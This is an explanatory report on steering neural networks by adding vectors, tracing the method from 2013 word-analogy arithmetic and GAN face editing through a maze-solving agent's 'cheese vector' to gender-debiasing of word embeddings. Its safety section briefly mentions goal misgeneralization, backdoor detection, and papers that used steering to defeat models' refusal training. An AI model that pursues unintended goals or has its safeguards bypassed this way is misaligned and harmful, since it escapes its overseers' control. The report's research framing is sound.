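# Steering neural networks by adding vectors before large language models: word vectors, image generators and a maze-solving agent

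## What it means to steer a network by adding a vector

Steering by vector addition changes what a trained neural network does without retraining it. A researcher chooses a point in the network's computation and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the numbers there, which changes the result. Researchers have used this arithmetic since at least 2013, when they solved word analogies with it, and a few years later they used it to add smiles to generated faces. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, took it up widely only around 2023. Whether they overlooked it for ten years or had good reason not to use it depends partly on what the technique does, because adding a vector has rather different effects in different kinds of network.

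### Layers, activations and latent vectors

A neural network is a series of calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, sums the products, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. Its output is the next layer's input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers compute, called activations, vary with the input. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

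The activations of a layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. A vector marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers, so a vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. The arithmetic is the same for a vector of a thousand numbers. Subtracting one point from another gives the step from the first to the second, and the same step can be added to a third point.

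Some vectors exist before a network starts to compute. An embedding is the learned vector that stands for a word. A latent vector is the list of numbers from which an image generator makes a picture, and the set of all latent vectors a model can accept is its latent space. Many of the generators in this history are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which learn by competing with a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) built a GAN that turned 100 random numbers into an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

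### The common operation

One formula covers nearly every method in this history:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the vector at the chosen point, v is the vector the researcher adds, and α, the coefficient, is a number that multiplies v. The result, h', replaces h. A positive α pushes h towards the property v represents, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. When h consists of a network's activations, v is called a steering vector.

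The notation has hardly changed. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) writes an edit to a latent vector z as z + αn, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes an edit to a language model's activations as x ← x + αv.

The formula works only if adding the vector has much the same effect from any starting point. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept, such as smiling or honesty, as a direction in its space of activations. This strong assumption sometimes fails. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* notes that adding a scaled vector works when the concept lies along a straight line, and addresses the case where it does not. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rely on the weaker claim that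 roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for the method to be useful.

The size of the step matters even when the direction is right. When Shen and colleagues moved a latent vector too far, the edited face stopped looking like the same person. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, chose their coefficients by trial and usually kept them below 15. Coefficients do not carry over from one experiment to another, because the effect depends on the length of v as well as on α.

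### Four ways to obtain the vector

The cheapest method needs two inputs that differ mainly in one respect, a contrast pair. Turner and colleagues ran a language model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted:

v = h₊ − h₋

Whatever the two forward passes have in common cancels out, but any accidental difference between the two inputs stays in the vector along with the intended one.

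Averaging over groups reduces the accidents. The researcher collects examples with the property and examples without it, and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

v = (average of h with the property) − (average of h without it)

Radford and colleagues found early on that arithmetic on the latent vectors of single images gave unstable results, while averaging three images per concept gave consistent ones. Subtracting the average of one set of examples from the average of another gives what is called an attribute vector in work on image models and usually a difference in means in work on language models. If the examples come in matched pairs, this is the same as averaging the differences of many contrast pairs. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) found seven papers that had compared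 ways of calculating a vector from two sets of activations. Difference in means performed best in six of them.

Another way to find the vector is to train a classifier. Suppose someone labels many latent vectors by whether the resulting face wears glasses, then fits the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. Its normal n, the vector perpendicular to it, points in the shortest direction across. This is the n that Shen and colleagues added. The equivalent for activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the probe's weights as v.

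The normal and the difference in means can point in different directions. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, with covariance matrix Σ and means μ₊ and μ₋, the best boundary has the normal Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This points along the difference in means only in special cases, such as when the spread is equal in all directions. The normal is the direction that separates the groups most reliably, which may differ from the change that turns a typical member of one group into a typical member of the other. A normal also has no natural length, so α alone sets the size of the step.

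Finally, a researcher can skip the examples of a concept and search for a vector that produces a desired output. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, started from random numbers and adjusted them little by little, with the model's weights frozen, to make a chosen sentence x as probable as possible:

v = the z that maximizes Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎, z)

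Here xₜ is the word or word fragment at position t, x₍<t₎ is everything before it, and the sum runs over the sentence. Unlike subtraction, the search optimizes the vector directly for the desired output. However, each vector requires its own optimization, and Wehner and colleagues note that vectors fitted to one input this way failed to generalize to others.

### A worked example

The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which announced the maze experiments in March 2023, illustrates the contrast-pair method with an imaginary network that has only two activations. With an object visible in the maze the activations are (1, 3). With the object removed and everything else unchanged they are (0, 2). So

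v = (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Now let the agent walk to another square, with the object still in view, and suppose that the activations there are (2, 6). Subtracting the vector means setting α = −1:

h' = (2, 6) − (1, 1) = (1, 5).

This edit could change the agent's decision. Suppose the remaining layer scores "go left" as four times the first number and "go right" as the second number, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. Before the edit, the scores are 8 and 6, so the agent goes left. After the edit, they are 4 and 5, so it goes right. Halving the edit, with α = −0.5, gives (1.5, 5.5) and scores of 6 and 5.5, so the agent still goes left.

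On the starting square, the subtraction exactly restores the activations of a maze without the object, since (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). On any other square it might not, because removing the object there could have changed (2, 6) to (2, 3) or to something else. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a vector measured in one situation works in another.

### Three places where a vector can act

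*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) made word arithmetic famous with the example *king − man + woman*. Here h is a stored embedding, and a search for the word nearest the sum finds *queen*. The calculation shows how training arranged the vocabulary, but it doesn't require a network to run, so there is no behaviour for it to change.

In an image generator, h is usually the latent vector at the input. Adding a smile vector to it produces a smiling face. If g is the generator, the edit replaces g(z) with g(z + αv). This changes the generator's input but not the generator, and the new input is often one that could have been drawn at random.

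A policy network takes an observation and gives a probability for each available action. Let e stand for the layers before the edit and g for the layers after it. For an observation x, adding the vector v, scaled by α, changes the output from g(e(x)) to g(e(x) + αv). In the maze experiments, subtracting a "cheese vector" halfway through the network changed the agent's behaviour: it went somewhere different when shown the same picture of the maze. Editing a language model's activations changes behaviour in the same sense, with the next word as the action.

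Mathematically, adding a vector changes the input to the later layers in both a generator and a policy. But a policy responds to an observation, and this difference matters because people who want to control a system care about what it does in a given situation. A generator fed random numbers has no such situation to respond to. Arithmetic on words and faces is therefore good evidence that training produces usable directions, but much weaker evidence that such a direction can redirect a system that makes decisions.

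In 2015, image researchers moved from changing a network's input to changing the activations inside it. Radford and colleagues found 200 groups of activations associated with windows in a generator of bedroom pictures and switched them off. Most of the new bedrooms had no windows, with other objects in their place. The researchers deleted activations rather than adding a vector.

### How steering differs from retraining and from changing the input

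Retraining, including the lighter form called fine-tuning, changes the network's weights, so it can affect the response to every input. It usually requires demonstrations of good behaviour or human judgements of which behaviour is better. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the paper that followed the blog post, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) stress that they steered their agent without extra training data.

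Changing the input does not alter the weights. For a language model this means rewriting the prompt, and for a maze agent it means moving the cheese. The approach is quick and easy to undo, but someone has to find an input that has the desired effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that sometimes none exists. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have what it needs to write eloquent mathematics, but there may be no prompt that brings this out, because nothing in the training text combined the two. Adding vectors might activate the eloquence and the mathematics at once. They offer this example as a reason to try the method, but did not test that case.

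Steering changes neither the weights nor the input, and its effect ends when the vector is no longer added. Ostermann and colleagues compared the three approaches using published results, and they rate steering well for reversibility and for needing little data. They also warn that it doesn't guarantee robustness or safety. One reason is that properties can be entangled, so a step along the direction for one may change another.

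Steering is closer to retraining than it looks, because adding a vector to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. If a layer computes Wx + b, where W holds its weights and b its biases, adding αv gives Wx + (b + αv). Mini and colleagues describe their own edit as a custom bias term. Steering differs from retraining mostly in how the numbers are found, by a subtraction instead of a long search over examples. A vector found by optimization is somewhere in between. Task vectors, which *ChainSearch* (2026) lists for contrast, apply similar arithmetic to the weights themselves. They are differences between the weights of two models, so the second model has to be trained first.

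### What counts as a safety tool

In this report, a safety tool is a way to find, reduce or test for unwanted behaviour. Adding a vector is a safety tool only when it serves one of those purposes. A smile vector and a vector against deception would be added in the same way, but only the second would address a hazard.

Goal misgeneralization is one reason researchers wanted tools that work on a network's internals. A system with this problem competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to teach. It can pass every test that resembles its training, so Mini and colleagues argue for studying its internal goals as well as its behavior.

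All three uses now have examples in language models. Wehner and colleagues cite work that identified backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, by searching for influential directions. Turner and colleagues lowered the average toxicity score of one model's text from 0.134 to 0.112, but made the text somewhat less fluent. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses steering to test how far a model's output depends on a given concept. But Wehner and colleagues also describe a series of papers that used steering to defeat the training that makes models refuse harmful requests.

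### Main dates

Word arithmetic became widely known in 2013, and Radford and colleagues applied it to the latent vectors of a GAN in 2015. Attribute vectors, such as the smile vector, had spread through image research by 2017. Shen and colleagues obtained directions from classifiers in 2019, and Subramani and colleagues published steering vectors for a language model in May 2022. The maze experiments followed in March 2023, and Turner and colleagues released the first version of their paper on steering language models that August.

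## Word vector arithmetic, 2013 to 2016

The sum *king − man + woman* uses the same geometry as a model of analogy that psychologists tested on students in 1973. Forty years later, researchers found that the model sometimes worked on vectors that a neural network had learned from text.

### Analogies as parallelograms

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that A is to B as C is to D when the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D. The four points then form a parallelogram. Given only A, B and C, the ideal answer lies at

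I = C + B − A

Usually no word lies exactly at I, so the model predicts that people choose the available answer nearest to I most often, the next nearest less often, and so on.

The coordinates came from a study by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked subjects to rate how different 30 mammals were from one another on a scale from 0 to 10. A computer program then placed the animals in three dimensions so that the distances matched the ratings as well as possible. The dimensions corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness. Rumelhart and Abrahamson drew animals at random from this space to make 30 questions, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", and 35 students ranked four possible answers to each. The students ranked the animal nearest to the ideal point first 70.9% of the time and the farthest animal first 4.6% of the time.

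A second experiment used pairs of questions that had different animals but the same ideal point, such as "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" If only the ideal point matters, students' choices from the same list of answers should be similar for both questions. They mostly were, though the differences were somewhat larger than chance would explain. In a third experiment, students learned three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, only from analogies, and then rated how much each differed from the real ones. The ratings correlated with the distances in Henley's space at 0.90 to 0.95, about as well as ratings of real animals did.

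Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not think that the model covered all meaning. It did not handle hierarchies well, since the word *animal* has no obvious place among the animals. Finding coordinates was also laborious because it required rating every pair of words. Thirty mammals make 435 pairs, while a vocabulary of 82,000 words makes about 3.4 billion.

### The 2013 analogy experiments

A neural network can find coordinates from text alone. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took theirs from a recurrent language model, a network that reads one word at a time, keeps a running summary of the sentence and predicts the next word. At each step t it computes

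s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t−1))

y(t) = g(Vs(t))

Here w(t) represents the current word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. The summary is s(t), and y(t) holds a probability for each possible next word. The function f squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and g turns scores into probabilities. U, W and V are tables of weights. Multiplying U by w(t) selects the current word's column of U, and these columns are the word vectors. Training adjusted them only to improve the predictions, with no explicit information about grammar, meaning or analogies.

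The researchers trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000 words. They made vectors of 80, 320 and 640 numbers, and a combined set of 1,600. To answer a question of the form a:b :: c:?, they scaled every vector to length one, computed

q = b − a + c

and searched the vocabulary for the word d with the highest cosine similarity to q:

cos(d, q) = (d · q) / (‖d‖ ‖q‖)

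The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

The main test had 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" For comparison, the researchers ran the same text through latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

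| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, 320 numbers (its best) | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Recurrent, 80 numbers | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Recurrent, 640 numbers | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Recurrent, 1,600 numbers | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

Guessing would score a small fraction of one percent, so 39.6% was remarkable for a network not trained on the task, though the arithmetic still failed on most questions. It was far more accurate on verbs than on adjectives.

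A neural language model that Mnih and Hinton published in 2009 also produced such vectors. Its vectors, trained on only 37 million words of text, scored 18.7% on a reduced set of 6,632 questions. The smallest vectors from the recurrent network scored 19.0% on the same questions.

A second test, of meaning, used 69 relations from a public competition, each with three or four example pairs. The task was to rank other pairs by how well they fitted the relation. One question, for example, was how well *dish* and *bowl* fit the relation between *clothing* and *shirt*. Because all four words are known, the score is the cosine similarity between *shirt* − *clothing* + *dish* and *bowl*, averaged over the example pairs. The best vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference order, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system and 0.149 for LSA.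 Mikolov and colleagues had not tuned their vectors for the competition but still beat a system built for it, although the agreement was weak.

### Finding *queen*

A small example with invented vectors shows the search. Leave out the scaling to length one, and let *man* be (1, 1), *woman* (1, 3), *king* (4, 1) and *queen* (4, 3.2). Then

king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3).

The word nearest to the sum, (4, 3), is *queen*, which is 0.2 away and has a cosine similarity to it of 0.9995. *Man* scores 0.990, *king* 0.922 and *woman* 0.822. *Man*, at (1, 1), ranks second even though it is the farthest of the four from the sum, because cosine similarity ignores length and the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

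This is the formula h' = h + αv, where h is the vector for *woman*, v is the vector for *king* minus the vector for *man*, and α = 1. Here v comes from a single contrast pair. The result is used only to look up a word and doesn't change any network's behaviour. The researchers could have run an early test of steering by putting the sum into the recurrent network in place of a word's own vector and checking which next words it predicted, but the paper reports no such experiment.

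### word2vec

The recurrent network took about eight weeks to train on one processor. Mikolov moved to Google, where he and three colleagues removed the middle layer, which required heavy computation. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* describes the two simpler models they built. The first, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors for the four words before it and the four words after it. The second, skip-gram, predicts the words around a given word. The word2vec software implements both. Training on 783 million words with one processor took about three days for skip-gram and about one day for continuous bag-of-words.

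The paper also introduced a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. The researchers trained the recurrent network and skip-gram on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per vector. The recurrent network correctly answered 9% of the questions about meaning and 36% of those about grammar, compared with 55% and 59% for skip-gram. A skip-gram model with 1,000 numbers per vector, trained on six billion words, reached 65.6% overall. The scoring was strict in counting synonyms as mistakes, but the search for each answer skipped the three words in the question, which made the test easier. Critics later attacked that rule.

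The errors show that some relations fit only loosely. Given *copper* and its symbol *Cu*, the arithmetic correctly returned *Au* for *gold* but returned *plutonium* for *uranium*. Given *Berlusconi* and his first name, *Silvio*, it returned *Barack* for *Obama* but *Medvedev* for *Putin*. Averaging the differences from ten example pairs, instead of using one pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. This average is a difference in means, which later became the standard method for computing steering vectors.

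*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to phrases. Subtracting *Montreal* from *Montreal Canadiens* and adding *Toronto* gives another ice hockey team, the *Toronto Maple Leafs*. The paper's best model answered 72% of such analogy questions correctly after training on about 33 billion words, and 66% after six billion. Plain addition also worked, and the nearest entry to *Vietnam* + *capital* was *Hanoi*, although *Russian* + *river* gave *Moscow* first and *Volga River* second.

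The same paper sketched an explanation for why adding word vectors can combine their meanings. Training makes each word's vector represent, on a logarithmic scale, how likely other words are to appear near it. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum of two vectors favours words that are likely to appear near both. *Volga River* often appears with both *Russian* and *river*, so its vector is close to their sum. Mikolov and colleagues also argued that skip-gram's simplicity did not fully explain the straight-line structure, because the recurrent network was highly non-linear and its analogies also improved with more data.

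### From word counts to directions

No one trained these models to solve analogies, so the parallelograms must come from the text. Later theories start from how often words occur together. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, χ) = log [ p(w, χ) / (p(w) p(χ)) ]

Here p(w) and p(χ) are the frequencies of two words, and p(w, χ) is the probability of finding them close together. Suppose one word has a frequency of 0.001 and the other 0.002. If they were unrelated, they would appear close together with a probability of 0.000002. If they appear together ten times as often as that, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that appear together less often than chance would predict have a negative PMI.

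Now compare *king* with *queen*. In 2014 Pennington, Socher and Manning, who built a rival set of vectors called GloVe, suggested that for any other word χ

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

where p(χ | king) is the probability of seeing χ near *king*. Both ratios are close to 1 when χ is a neutral word such as *food*. Both are above 1 for *he* and below 1 for *she*. The logarithm of the left side equals PMI(king, χ) − PMI(queen, χ), because the frequency of χ cancels out, and the right side works in the same way. So if we describe each word by its PMI with every word in the vocabulary, we get

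king − queen ≈ man − woman

which is the parallelogram. It already exists in a table of counts, before any network comes in.

Such a description is as long as the vocabulary, but a word2vec vector has only a few hundred numbers. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) connected the two by analysing skip-gram with negative sampling, a fast training method. For every real pair of neighbouring words, the method draws k random words and adjusts the vectors to distinguish the real pair from the random ones. Each word has two vectors, v for its role as the central word and u for its role as a neighbour. The estimated probability that a pair is real is σ(v · u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

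The best possible estimate is the actual share of real pairs among all the pairs of those two words, which is p(w, χ) / (p(w, χ) + k p(w) p(χ)). Setting the two equal and solving for the dot product gives

v · u = PMI(w, χ) − log k

So training compresses a huge table of PMI values, shifted by a constant, into two much narrower tables of vectors, a process called matrix factorization. When Levy and Goldberg factorized the table directly with a standard algorithm, the resulting vectors did at least as well as skip-gram's on word similarity tests but worse on analogies. They suspected this was because skip-gram gives some pairs more weight than others.

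In a companion paper, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, pointed out that the analogy search has a humbler description. With vectors of length one, the search looks for the word d that maximizes

d · (b − a + c) = d · b − d · a + d · c

The formula selects a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* and unlike *man*. This reading doesn't require the space to have a direction for gender. Both readings give the same answer to every question, so accuracy on the test doesn't show which is right. The difference matters for steering, which relies on the same vector having much the same effect from many starting points.

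### Why the parallelogram survives compression

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, defended the idea that directions represent relations between words, but saw a gap in the explanation. The factorization result holds exactly only if the vectors have very many dimensions. With low-dimensional vectors, the dot products missed the PMI values by 17% on average, and comparing candidate answers involves six dot products. The best answer usually beats the second best by less than this error, so the arithmetic should fail, but it works.

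Their solution begins with a simplified model of how text arises. A "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly through space, and at each moment the probability of a word is proportional to exp(c · v), where v is the word's vector. Two words then occur together often if the same topics favour both. On the assumption that word vectors point evenly in all directions, Arora and colleagues proved that, up to small errors,

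log p(w, w') = ‖v + v'‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) = ‖v‖² / 2d − log Z

where d is now the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. To get the PMI, subtract the second expression, once for each word, from the first. The constants cancel, and so do the squared lengths, because ‖v + v'‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖v'‖² + 2v · v'. This leaves

PMI(w, w') ≈ v · v' / d.

The same assumption explains why the errors have so little effect. Each word in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for the difference between the vectors of *king* and *queen*, because the word's PMIs with *king* and *queen* constrain its vector's dot product with that difference. This makes tens of thousands of equations for a few hundred unknowns, so the errors largely average out. According to the theorem, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the vocabulary. For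 the 68,430 words in the experiments and a typical 300 dimensions, that factor is roughly a fifteenth. The theorem also offers a reason why vectors with fewer dimensions do better on analogies.

Some of the theory's predictions held up on vectors from English Wikipedia. The theory requires the sum of exp(c · v) over the vocabulary to be nearly the same for every topic, and for 1,000 random directions it mostly stayed within 10% of its average. The theory also predicts that a vector's squared length rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the correlation was 0.75. But the proof assumes that the ratios of *king* to *queen* and *man* to *woman* match, so it explains how low-dimensional vectors preserve this regularity in the text but not where the regularity comes from.

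Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, also objected to the geometry. The model of Arora and colleagues gives each word one vector for both of its roles, which puts a mathematical condition on the PMI table that real text does not meet. Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase instead. A word paraphrases a group of words if the same neighbours are likely around it as around the whole group, as *king* roughly paraphrases *man* and *royal* together. They extend this to two groups, and show that "man is to king as woman is to queen" amounts to saying that {man, queen} paraphrases {woman, king}. It follows that

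queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error is small if the same words tend to appear around both pairs. The dependence error arises because the words within a pair are not statistically independent. For example, *woman* and *king* may appear together more or less often than they would by chance. Each pair contributes a dependence error, and one is subtracted from the other, so they partly cancel when the pairs are alike. The constant log k also cancels, since each side of the equation has two words.

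This account gives clearer conditions for when an analogy should fail than the earlier ones did. It also allows for false successes, where errors happen to cancel and a sum lands near an unrelated word. Its weak point is compression, because Allen and Hospedales prove the result for full PMI descriptions and assume that word2vec's short vectors preserve sums well enough. Arora and colleagues had explained that step, but relied on strong assumptions about the shape of the space.

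### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, built a model that they could solve exactly. In the simplest version every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, written as +1 or −1. With royal first and male second, *king* is (+1, +1), *queen* (+1, −1), *man* (−1, +1) and *woman* (−1, −1). On these lists the arithmetic is exact:

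(+1, +1) − (−1, +1) + (−1, −1) = (+1, −1)

This returns to the 1973 paper, where Rumelhart and Abrahamson illustrated their rule by placing eight family terms at the corners of a cube.

The question is why vectors learned from text should resemble such lists. The model's central assumption is that each attribute influences a word's company independently of the others. The effects of the attributes then multiply, and the logarithm in the PMI turns the product into a sum. If both values of each attribute are equally common, the PMI of two words with attributes a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … is

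PMI = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …

where γₖ measures how strongly attribute k affects which words occur together. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are √γ₁a₁, √γ₂a₂ and so on. Factorizing the PMI table therefore recovers the attributes, each on its own axis and stretched by its strength, and analogies hold exactly. Without the logarithm, products of several attributes come in as well, and the parallelograms bend as the vectors get longer. On Wikipedia text, too, vectors from the logarithm did better than vectors from the raw ratios.

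The model explains why analogies still worked in a 2020 experiment by Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, who had removed from a body of text every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify a relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a table of 65,536 cells, of which only 256, or 0.4%, belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. Emptying those cells hardly changes the main patterns in the table, because *king* and *queen* differ in how often they occur with all the other words. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on a Wikipedia table of 10,000 words by setting the relevant cells to zero. Accuracy fell very little, except when the vectors had enough dimensions to pick up the noise that the deletion added. The gender direction therefore reflects a broad pattern across the vocabulary and does not depend on *king*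 and *queen* appearing together.

They also added random noise to the model and deleted 85% of its words, and the analogies still held. Real vocabularies differ from the model in other ways. A word such as *bank* has several meanings, and some attributes form hierarchies, a difficulty Rumelhart and Abrahamson also met with *animal*. The paper also disputes Arora and colleagues' assumption that the vectors are evenly spread. An even spread would make every independent pattern in the PMI table equally strong, but in real text their strengths vary widely.

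### Similar additions inside language models

Later language models compute a new vector for each word in its context, through many non-linear layers, so the theories above don't directly apply to them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar all the same. They studied transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running vector, from which the last step reads off the next word. One part of the layer, the attention block, brings in information from earlier words. The other, the feedforward block, computes an update o from the running vector x and adds it:

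x' = x + o

The running vector keeps the same format throughout, so one can apply the model's last step after any layer to see which word it would choose there. The researchers did this with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They gave it a question about the capital of Somalia with the answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. From layer 15 to layer 18, the leading word was *Poland*. At layer 19, the feedforward block changed it to *Warsaw*.

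They then tested whether this update meant "Warsaw" or something more like "capital of". They saved the vector o and gave the model a meaningless text that repeated the words "table mug free China", replacing the output of the feedforward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. *Beijing* became the model's top prediction, though nothing in the text hinted at capitals. Across the countries they tried, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and came first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalizing a word put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%. The most common failure was that the vector had no effect, as happened with 37% of the capitals. Subtracting the capitalization vector pushed the model towards lower case.

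Unlike the word searches of 2013, these experiments changed what a network did while it was running. They appeared in May 2023, two months after the maze experiments. Merullo and colleagues also obtained their vectors differently, by copying an update the model had computed rather than subtracting one input from another. The model seems to use such updates to recall facts from training. Removing many of the feedforward blocks did much less harm when the answer was already in the prompt. In a larger model, GPT-J, the capitalization vector worked well and the other two had weaker effects. The researchers found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. Word2vec-style arithmetic also tends to fail on other relations, such as a country and its official language, which several countries may share.

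## Bias directions and doubts about analogies, 2016 to 2020

The vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with *queen* also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* for word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They tried to remove such stereotypes by deleting a direction from the vectors, an early attempt to remove an unwanted property this way.

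They were worried because search engines and programs that read CVs relied on word vectors. They imagined a search for computer science students that finds two web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary. Male names lie closer than female names to computer science terms, so a search engine using the vectors could rank John's page above Mary's. They noted that Ben Schmidt had independently proposed a simpler version of their method in a 2015 blog post.

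### Finding and deleting a gender direction

A single pair of words gives a poor estimate of the gender direction because words have other uses. *Man*, for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. So Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, so the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the direction along which they varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation and, scaled to length one, is the gender direction g.

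For a word vector w, also of length one, the dot product w · g measures how far the word leans towards female or male. The researchers first tried the simpler direction *she* − *he* on occupations. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* lay at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the male end. The occupations' positions correlated at 0.51 with the stereotypes that American crowd workers reported. They also correlated at 0.81 with the positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so the pattern was not limited to Google News.

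The main step, called neutralizing, removes a word's component along g:

w' = w − (w · g)g

and then rescales the result to length one. This is the formula h' = h + αv with v = g and α = −(w · g), so each word gets its own coefficient, exactly large enough to bring its gender component to zero. Suppose that g is (1, 0) and *nurse* is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6, the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1).

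Words such as *mother* and *queen* should keep their gender. The researchers used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 such words, then trained a classifier to find more, bringing the total to 6,449 of the three million entries. They treated the rest as neutral.

Neutralizing alone leaves a problem with pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, which differ in more than gender. *Babysit*, for example, is much closer to *grandmother*. A second step, equalizing, averages the two vectors and removes the average's component along g. Call the result ν. The new vectors are

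grandmother' = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

grandfather' = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Both have length one and differ only along g. A neutralized word has no component along g, so it is now equally similar to both. But equalizing also erases legitimate differences, such as the fact that *grandfather* can also be a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule.

To test the method, the researchers had a program search for pairs of words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as *she* − *he*. Ten crowd workers judged each of the best 150 pairs. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the pairs, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, before the edit and in 6% after it. The number of appropriate pairs, such as *queen* and *king*, stayed about the same. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. The vectors performed about as well as before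 on standard benchmarks. Two word similarity scores went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the analogy score stayed at 57.0.

Part of the drop from 19% to 6% follows from the algebra. If *she* and *he* are among the equalized pairs, their difference lies exactly along g. The difference between two neutralized words has no component along g, so the program gives every such pair a score of zero. The test therefore measured bias mainly along the direction that the method had removed.

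Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could also affect the similarity between words that have no gender. For example, *receptionist* was much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to the gender direction. After the edit, *receptionist* moved down the list of occupations close to *softball*, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* moved up. They presented this only as a promising example, because they had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias the vectors contained.

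### Recovering the bias

Suppose *captain* is (−0.8, −0.6) in the example above. Neutralizing turns it into (0, −1), while *nurse* becomes (0, 1). Neither word has a gender component left, but the second number still separates them. If words stereotyped as female usually have a positive second number and words stereotyped as male a negative one, anyone can recover the stereotypes from the edited vectors.

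Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real vectors. They examined the neutralized Google News vectors and gender-neutral GloVe, a set that Zhao and colleagues (2018) had trained so that most information about gender went into the last number of each vector, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg compared each set with an ordinary version and labelled words as male or female by their original bias, leaving out words with a gender by definition.

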